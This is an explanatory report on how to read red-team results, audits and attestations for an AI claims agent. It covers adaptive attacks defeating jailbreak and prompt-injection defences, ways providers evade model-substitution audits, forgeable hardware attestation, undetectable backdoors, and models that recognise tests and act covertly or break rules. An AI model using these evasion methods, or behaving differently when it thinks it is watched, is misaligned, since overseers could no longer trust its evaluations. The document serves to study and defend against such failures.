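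### Breaking into servers and fooling a model

In a penetration test, testers try, with the owner's permission, to break into computers, networks and accounts. They might find an unpatched server, a weak password or a copy of the payment system's key in a forgotten backup. In a red-team test of a model or agent, testers send the system text, images or documents and try to get it to do something its owner has forbidden. They usually don't attack the servers.

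"Red team" has an older and broader meaning. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a practice common in cybersecurity and the military, in which security experts or members of an organisation attack the organisation's systems and practices, sometimes while a "blue team" responds. Such a team might phone the supplier's help desk and persuade someone to reset a password. A supplier that says it "red-teams" its product could mean this kind of exercise, or just that two engineers spent an afternoon trying offensive prompts.

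A penetration test checks whether an outsider can obtain the key to the payment system, while a red-team test of the agent checks whether an email can cause a payment that breaks the insurer's rules. A good result on one is very little evidence about the other, because a fraudster can email the agent the same way honest claimants do, without breaking into anything.

A penetration tester who gets in through an unpatched server can usually name the patch that fixes the flaw, and repeating the attack will show whether the patch worked. But a language model can respond differently to the same email sent twice, and training it to resist one wording may not change its response to a paraphrase. Red teams therefore often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

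Finding some attacks requires both kinds of tester. An attacker might send an email that gets the agent to reveal a password, then use that password to log in to a server. If one firm tests the servers and another tests the agent, each may assume that testing this path is the other's job.

### One success and no successes

If even one of the 300 emails had made the agent pay a fraudster, the committee would know that the claim "no email can bring about a payment outside the insurer's rules" is false. This would be true however skilled the tester was, though a success by a clumsy tester would be more worrying than one by an expert.

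A clean result shows only that these testers, with their methods and in the time they had, did not find a way in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of the company's most capable released model. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a note similarly cautioning that the absence of observed failures in tests of the model's own behavior does not establish reliability across settings.

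The insurer's own claim is weaker than "no email" because it allows one success in a thousand, so one success in 300 would not refute it. An agent that failed on exactly one hostile email in a thousand would fail at least once in 26% of 300-email tests. But if an email succeeds, the testers should send it again, perhaps 20 times, because a fraudster who found it would do the same. If it works every time, the average over all 300 emails no longer matters much.

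### What 300 clean attempts allow

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the bound is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. The probability that the rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the committee had reason to believe before the test.

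A rate of 1% is far too high for the insurer. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 hostile emails a year, the insurer should expect five improper payments, ten times as many as its claim allows.

| True success rate | Chance that 300 attempts all fail | Expected improper payments from 500 emails a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 0.5 |
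| 1 in 500 | 55% | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 in 20 | about 1 in 5 million | 25 |

The test would almost certainly expose an agent that obeyed one hostile email in 20. But it can hardly distinguish an agent that just meets the insurer's claim from one that fails twice as often, because both would probably pass. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to support the claim with the same 95% confidence.

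### Where the formula breaks down

All of this assumes the attempts are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the testers wrote six emails and made 50 small variations of each. If all the variations of an email succeed or fail together, the testers effectively made six attempts. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 39% instead of 1%.

The formula also assumes that real attacks will resemble the test attacks. The measured rate is an average over the emails the testers chose to write. If someone else chooses the attacks, the rate can be very different, even with the same model and the same set of techniques.

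*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The organisation collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques for jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's refusals. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biological weapons.

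| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If each universal jailbreak in these counts is a separate attack, about 6% of random attacks and 77% of expert-guided attacks succeeded on Grok 4.5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. For either model, one could put a tight bound on the success rate of random attacks and learn almost nothing about the success rate of expert-guided ones.

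A fraudster is more like the expert than the random search, and can also mount an adaptive attack, changing each attempt in response to what failed. Such attempts are not independent and do not come from any fixed distribution.

Suppose one possible wording in 10,000 fools the insurer's agent every time. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings would miss it 97% of the time. The 1% bound would still be correct for wordings picked the way the testers picked them, but it wouldn't protect the insurer from a fraudster who found the wording that works.

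### Twelve defences, attacked again

People who design defences for language models often test them against a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

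The researchers had four methods of attack. Three were automated, with a program that proposed an attack, scored the result and improved the next proposal. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose a method they expected to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, in case a program had only exploited a flaw in the scoring software.

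| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
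| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |
| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

Where both figures come from the same benchmark, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than the fixed collections of standard attacks. Against MetaSecAlign, 2% of the standard attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate of standard attacks was as low as 1%. A supplier that tested any of these defences only on the standard attacks could have written an honest and very reassuring two-page summary that left out the risk from adaptive attacks.

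The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly tested each one the way its original paper did. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind and Model Armor is a Google product, so the study did not only test competitors' defences.

There are two fair objections to applying these results to the insurer, and the first is about cost. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence would hold, not how expensive it was to defeat. They argue that a defence isn't secure in any deep sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. That is the right standard for a researcher who claims to have solved prompt injection, but an insurer may be content if the attack costs more than a fraudulent claim pays.

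The contestants defeated every defence put before them with only limited information and feedback, which weakens the other objection, that the attackers had unrealistic help. The automated search did have such help when it attacked a filter, because it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a fraudster who emails an insurer mostly learns whether the money arrives. But on a selected subset of the tasks, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. The 76% success rate against MELON also came from an attacker with no specific knowledge of the defence, so keeping it secret helped only a little.

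Several hundred people trying different ideas will together find attacks that a supplier's two testers won't. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. Many fraudsters are unsophisticated. But the researchers conclude that even a test that tries as hard as possible to break a defense can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

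### One contest, four success rates

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the testing company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the largest public test of AI agents up to that time. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare, with simulated tools and explicit rules. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. An AI system judged their attempts, and government experts could review disputed cases.

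One could summarise the result in at least four ways:

- About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, or just over 62,000 out of 1.8 million.
- Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions, where a session could include several attempts.
- In sessions with indirect prompt injection, the figure was 27.1%. For getting an agent to perform a forbidden action in this way, it was 36.8%.
- Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and the participants managed to elicit every type of forbidden behaviour.

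All four are correct. A supplier would prefer the first, but the third is closest to the insurer's problem, because a fraudster's email is an indirect injection meant to trigger a forbidden action. When the supplier reports a percentage, the committee should ask what it is a percentage of.

The contest participants made about 900 attempts each on average, about three times the 300 attempts in the insurer's file.

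The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. A fraudster can therefore practise on a similar model and send the insurer only the email that works. The insurer's logs would then show no earlier failures to raise the alarm.

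These figures may overstate the risk from current models, since developers have replaced most of the models from spring 2025. Size and general ability did not explain which agents resisted attacks better, so a newer model is safer only if its developer has worked on this problem in particular.

### Attacks on some systems now take longer

There is decent evidence that some developers have made their models harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests related to biological weapons. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the newer one, using a new kind of attack. The experts had managed to jailbreak every system they had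 tested.

An expert who gave up after five hours, or 300 attempts at one a minute, would have found no universal jailbreak in the newer model. For a well-defended system, the time skilled testers took to succeed may therefore be more useful than a success rate, and testers who find nothing should at least report how long they tried.

Protection against jailbreaks has improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers concentrate their strongest defences on a few catastrophic subjects, which don't include paying fraudulent car claims, so the insurer shouldn't assume that its agent has the stronger protection.

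Some of the 2026 results look better still. In FAR.AI's test, it cost about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search cost more than $14,200 on the other two models and found none. Because the search used only publicly available techniques, this shows that two developers have dealt with known attacks, but not how their models would fare against someone who spent a week inventing a new one. Alongside the test, FAR.AI published a shared minimal standard for safeguards that relies only on defences developers already use, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

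People who invent new attacks were still succeeding in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Automation could undo some of the increase in the effort attacks require, because once an expert has spent a day on an attack, the next person may only need to run a program.

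Most of this evidence concerns users who want forbidden information. OpenAI has also tested attacks that place hostile instructions in material an agent reads. It reports that the share its models resisted in an internal automated test rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the insurer's agent ran on this model and fraudsters sent it 500 hostile emails a year, about as effective as OpenAI's test attacks. About one would succeed, compared with about 19 at the earlier rate.

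This is a big improvement for anyone who pays claims, but the new rate of 0.21% is still about twice the maximum implied by the insurer's claim, and fraudsters who do better than OpenAI's program could push it higher. The developer also measured this rate itself, and it tested a model rather than the supplier's agent, whose prompts, tools and permissions could make it easier or harder to fool.

Making an attack take more effort does protect the insurer to some extent, because fraudsters have limited budgets. An attack that costs £10,000 to find and brings in one payment of £1,200 isn't worth looking for. But if the same email works on 40 insurers that bought the same agent, it could bring in £48,000. The committee should therefore compare the cost of an attack with everything the attacker could gain from reusing it.

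### What a usable test report contains

The insurer's two-page summary would be much more informative if it answered eight questions.

- *What exactly did the testers attack?* The report should identify the version of the model, the prompts, the tools and the permissions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* recounts an assessment in which Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The investigators then discovered that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Had they stopped after the first success, the report would have described a product that nobody uses.

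- *Which defences were on?* OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the additional safeguards that protect the public product, so they measure one layer of defence. In another test, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an earlier model went after off-limits systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. The company says that these figures apply to the test conditions, without cyber safeguards, and not to normal use. A supplier could make the opposite mistake and test with a strict filter that it later loosens for customers.

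- *Who were the testers?* Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyse a ten-day contest with 217 active participants and 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. If a supplier had hired one of these people at random to test that last system, it would have had about a 66% chance of a clean report on a system with a known way in. With five people working separately, the chance falls to about 13%.

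- *How long did they spend?* The report should give hours of skilled work as well as attempts, because a program can make 300 attempts in a few minutes.

- *What could they see and change?* Testers who know how the defences work will find more in the same time, and Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. A clean result from testers who had this information is much stronger than one from testers who had to guess. For the claims agent, the report should also say whether they could send attachments and photographs or only plain text.

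- *Why did they stop?* They may have reached a number of attempts fixed in advance, run out of money or run out of ideas. Only the last of these is evidence that the system is hard to break. It would be worse if the supplier could end the test whenever it liked, because it could then stop while the result was still clean.

- *What were all the failures?* The committee needs every success, including any that the supplier has since fixed, and every near miss, such as a payment that the agent attempted and other software blocked. It also needs to know who or what decided that an attempt had failed. Programs that grade a model's answers are often models themselves, and can be wrong. A grader that checks only the agent's reply would miss a payment made silently.

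- *Did anyone retest the fixes, and with what?* Sending the original attack again shows only that this attack no longer works. OpenAI describes a better routine for Astra, in which it retested old jailbreaks and also ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers.

The answers to the last two questions can change what "300 attempts, no success" means. For example, the testers might have made 300 attempts in June, of which 12 succeeded. The supplier might then have trained its filter on those 12 emails, sent the same 300 again in July and reported the July result. The summary would be true, but the July test would have measured little except whether the filter now blocked the 12 emails it had been trained on. The 1% bound wouldn't apply, because the supplier had fitted the system to the test.

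Even a full report applies only to the system as it was during the test, and only if the model behaved as it would with real customers.

The insurer can also make the result depend less on the testers' imagination. The testers could take the model's place, rather than try to fool it, and submit improper payments directly to the software that is supposed to check them. They could try a wrong payee, changed bank details, a sum above the limit and a large payment split into two small ones. If the software blocks them all, a fraudster who completely fools the model still can't use it to make any of those payments. The insurer's claims staff can probably write most of the list of payments to try, which is much shorter than the list of emails a fraudster could write.

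## Whether the evidence applies to the system in use

Every document in the insurer's file depends on the unstated premise that the system examined is the same, in every respect that matters, as the one the insurer will use. The supplier may have changed the system since the examination, or a different model may be answering. The examiners may not have had access to the part that matters. The agent may also behave better in a test than at work.

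The differences that matter between the system tested and the system in use depend on the claim. Microsoft's Copilot kept its certificate after adding another developer's models, but such a change can invalidate a finding about how a system handles hostile emails.

### Findings that expire

Suppose the testers attacked the claims agent in June and the insurer starts using it in September. In between, the supplier makes three reasonable changes: it rewrites the agent's instructions, adds a tool for looking up repair shops and moves to the developer's newest model. The 300 failed attacks were therefore made on a different system from the one the insurer uses.

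Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on, called validity conditions, and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Under what they call live certification, someone keeps a current record of the assumptions, and the certificate is flagged or downgraded after a material change until it is reviewed. A simpler alternative is to set an expiry date.

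The conditions on the insurer's red-team result might be:

- the exact version of the model, reached through the developer's own service;
- the agent's instructions and filter settings as they stood on 14 June;
- three tools, for reading email, looking up claims and issuing payments of up to £5,000;
- expiry after six months even if nothing changes, because attackers learn new methods.

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to the speed at which things change. Applied to the insurer, their scheme looks like this:

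| What may change | In the insurer's case | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and security routines | Who may approve changes to the agent | Every six or twelve months |
| Releases, retraining, incidents | A new model or a new payment tool | After each event |
| Settings and live behaviour | Filter exemptions, gradual drift in the agent's decisions | Continuously, by software |

It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. If every edit to the agent's instructions cancelled the test result, the insurer would never have a valid one. But a supplier that makes the decision has an obvious reason to call most changes minor. A workable compromise might be to rerun the old attacks after every edit, which can at least show whether the agent has got worse at resisting them, and to require a new test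 by skilled people whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

### Which model is answering

The supplier's software sends text to the licensed model and receives text back through an API, so neither the supplier nor the insurer can see what is running. The model's operator could save money by secretly using a smaller model, or by *quantising* the licensed one, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory.

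In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared samples of text from commercial APIs with samples from the models those APIs claimed to offer. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave output that differed statistically from that of Meta's published weights. A difference isn't necessarily fraud, because providers also use different software to run the same model.

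The worst figures come from resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They tested 24 endpoints from three such services. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more deviated substantially from the official version of the model. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Identity checks are probabilistic, and passing one doesn't show which model the service will use later. An insurer whose supplier buys directly from the developer or a large cloud company can expect far fewer of these problems.

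A dishonest provider can also try to evade detection. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways of doing so:

- *Quantise the model.* Programs trained to tell the output of quantised models from that of the originals were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.
- *Tell the model to lie.* With a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, other models often did so when asked.
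- *Substitute only sometimes.* When a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the kind of test that Gao and colleagues used did no better than chance.
- *Recognise the auditor.* A provider can send well-known test questions to the real model and everything else to the cheap one.

Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word works better, but many providers don't disclose them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider.

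Detection has improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The test adjusts for settings that an honest provider might have changed, then counts the answers that still look odd. It used 200 requests and cost less than $0.16 in API charges. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected none of the substitutions.

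In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and API-TAIL never detected it at a 10% rate. An old release is a likely substitute, and it may lack the latest defences against prompt injection. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

### Hardware that vouches for a model

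Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs a statement identifying the software it loaded, and a customer elsewhere can check the signature. This has little in common with an accountant's attestation in a SOC 2 report, because the chip's signature only identifies the software and involves no judgement of its quality.

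Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use remote attestation to tie an audit result to a particular model:

1. The auditor loads the tests and the developer loads the model into the protected area, both encrypted, so neither party has to show the other its secrets.
2. The machine runs the tests and signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log.
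3. When a customer later sends a prompt, a protected machine loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The customer gets the answer with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal, covers models with secret weights and gives a score for resistance to prompt injection as an example of what an auditor could certify. That is close to what the insurer needs, but the score would apply only to the model. To cover the agent, the signed statement would also have to identify the agent's instructions and tools. Microsoft's Azure service for confidential AI does part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

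Cost used to be a serious objection. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small, quantised model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.12 for the unquantised model on an unprotected graphics processor. Newer graphics processors have protection built in. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced throughput by less than 3% on a busy Nvidia H100, but by about 15% when the chip handled one request at a time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1–3% on a later chip when they configured it well and 30–40% with standard software. They work for a company called Confidential.ai, so it is reassuring that their 1–3% figure agrees with Cai and colleagues' result for a busy chip. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

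Availability is now the bigger problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the model services of Google Cloud and AWS don't offer this protection through their APIs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document it for theirs. Anthropic has published a technical design for such a service, but customers don't receive a signature they could check.

The signatures can also be forged. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, which let them work out the secret key behind Intel's attestations. With that key they could sign anything, and they passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs with no protection. Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks.

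An attacker has to install the device inside the machine, so closely guarded data centres resist the attack better, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out. Remote attestation therefore protects fairly well against a dishonest supplier that rents machines from a large cloud company, but much less well against one that keeps the machines in its own building.

A cryptographic proof that a certain model gave a certain answer could in principle replace trust in the hardware. Providers can produce such proofs, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cites a system that adds up to 15 minutes of work for a single token from a mid-sized model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking only a few answers. The provider publishes a hash of its model and commits to a record of how it computed each answer. An auditor posing as an ordinary user then demands proof for answers picked at random. This would probably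 catch a provider that cheats often, and honest providers would rarely have to produce the slow proofs.

### What examiners can see

In a *black-box* examination, the examiners send the system inputs and look at its outputs. In a *white-box* examination, they can also inspect the weights and the calculations inside the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access allows stronger attacks and a better understanding of the model, and lets examiners train it further to see what it might do. They also want "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and internal test results.

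Not everyone agrees. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising algorithm auditor complains that academics write about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves.

The disagreement is partly about which claim is being examined. Sending emails to the finished agent is the most direct test of the claim that no email can cause an improper payment. An examiner who studied only the model's weights would learn nothing about the payment tool, though white-box access would help the examiner find the emails worth sending. Black-box tests are a poor basis for claims about what a model might do in circumstances that nobody has tried. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat black-box access as a minimum and ask for more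 when an audit is meant to provide more confidence. They report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using protected hardware to give outsiders deeper access without leaks, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

There is a theoretical limit to what even complete access to a finished model can reveal. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about models that learn from labelled examples.

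The black-box result uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. A dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the model. If small details of the input encode a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Only the trainer has the key needed to produce a signature, so a tester without it could send 300 billion inputs and would almost certainly never trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes that the signatures are secure and that the tester has limited computing power. The proof applies to any model, but someone who could read the model's internals might notice the check.

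The white-box result is more surprising because an inspector can't find the backdoor even with the weights and all the training data. Some learning algorithms start by drawing random numbers and then fit the model around them. If the trainer draws those numbers in a special way, they look random to everyone else but contain a secret that works as a backdoor. The proof covers only certain algorithms that learn from random features, which are much simpler than the methods behind today's language models. Like most cryptography, it also assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard.

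In the white-box result, the trainer uses the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in the choice of random numbers, so checking the data and the code is not enough. But the attack fails if somebody else chooses the numbers and makes sure that the trainer uses them. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can learn by inspecting a finished model, but it does not rule out preventing the attack by controlling how the model is made. *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes one such control, in which protected hardware replays parts of a training run to check that the provider did what it promised.

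Real backdoors may be easier to deal with than the ones in the proofs. An attacker who only adds bad examples to the training data doesn't choose the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title, and it cites 2025 work on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

For the insurer, the payment check outside the model also limits what a backdoor could do.

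### Models that recognise a test

A black-box test shows how a system behaves in practice only if the system responds to the examiner's inputs as it would to anyone else's. Language models can often distinguish test inputs from ordinary ones.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions of real use and asked which were which. They scored the answers using AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The measurement is somewhat fragile, because questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another, and about 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions came from which model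 had written the replies.

Recognising a test when asked isn't the same as thinking about it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

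The newer model was much better at spotting tests, but a tester who only searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have concluded that it was less aware of them. Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six.

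Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, but recognizing a test can also make a model behave less safely, because it may see no harm in breaking a rule if it thinks nothing is real.

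A simple model shows what this could do to the insurer's test. Suppose the agent recognises a share *r* of the test emails and never obeys those, while the rest succeed at the rate *p* that real attacks would have:

measured success rate = (1 − *r*) × *p*

The real rate is 1.8 times the measured one if *r* is 45.5%, and ten times the measured one if *r* is 90%. In the second case, the upper bound of 1% from 300 clean attempts becomes 10%. These values of *r* are only illustrations. The experiments on covert action don't show how much recognition affects obedience to a fraudster's email, and the effect might be small.

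Testers can reduce the problem by making the test look like the system's ordinary work. They could hide their attacks in copies of real claims emails, with plausible names and bank details, and mix those emails with honest claims.

### What the insurer can check

A customer can check some parts of the premise much better than others.

| Part of the premise | What the insurer can check | What it has to take on trust |
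|---|---|---|
| Nothing important has changed | Whether the versions in the report match those in use; a contract can require notice of changes | That the supplier and the developer report every change |
| The named model is answering | The developer's bills to the supplier, which should show the model and the amount of use | That nobody substitutes a similar model now and then |
| The examiners could see enough | What access they had, and what the supplier refused | That the model has no hidden backdoor |
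| The agent behaves the same in use | Its response to test attacks planted among real emails | Its response to attacks unlike the planted ones |

The insurer is better placed than any outside auditor to make the last of these checks, because it has the real emails. It could plant one hostile email a week in the agent's ordinary work and set the payment software to hold any resulting payment. Fifty-two emails a year are far too few to confirm a rate of one in a thousand. But if the agent obeyed one such email in 20, the insurer would have a 93% chance of discovering this within a year, however well the agent had done in the supplier's test.

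## Audits of frontier AI developers

The insurer's supplier licenses its language model from a frontier AI developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the current limit of capability. None of the four documents in the file covers that company. An audit of the developer could provide the missing information to the insurer and to everyone else whose software runs on the same model.

In 2026, outside researchers worked in OpenAI's offices, read its internal code and studied the logs of an attack that its own agents had carried out. OpenAI set the terms of this work, and those terms strongly affect what a customer can learn from it.

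### What a test of the product misses

A developer runs many systems that its customers never see. Brundage and colleagues list intermediate versions of models, research models, previews for partners, copies adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the public product is well controlled even though a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company.

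A break-in at the developer also does more damage than one at the supplier, where an intruder might get the insurer's data from the servers. An intruder at the developer could take the model's weights, or tamper with a model in training and so affect every product built on it.

Poor decisions are especially hard to see from outside. Suppose a developer's staff find that a new model follows hidden instructions more readily than the old one, and the managers release it anyway because a competitor is about to launch. A red-team test of the product might find the weakness, but it wouldn't reveal that the managers knew about it or that they would probably do the same next time.

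Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Even a secret training run needs chips, so a company that can't account for its chips may be hiding something or may not know what its staff are running. Governance includes who wrote each document and what incentives they had, which helps an auditor decide how far to trust the document.

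### Four levels of assurance

To show how confident an auditor is in a conclusion about a developer, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | Trust in the company's statements | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Auditors take them largely at face value | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
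| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Auditors verify everything material, but assume the monitoring works | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
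| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Auditors assume the company may try to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

An AAL-1 audit can catch dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't show whether staff do what the documents say. An AAL-2 audit can show this for the areas the auditors sample, and it can expose a company that reports only its most favorable test results. Both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud, and a company that secretly ran a second copy of its model without safeguards could pass either.

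AAL-3 should catch most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They intend AAL-4 for such sceptics, and one use they have in mind is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

A high assurance level means the auditor is confident in its conclusions, which may be that a company's safeguards are very poor. Some professions wouldn't call work at AAL-1, the lowest level, an audit. Brundage and colleagues include it because it provides more evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

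In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level of current practice. They counted among its first examples a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of 2026 if somebody invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

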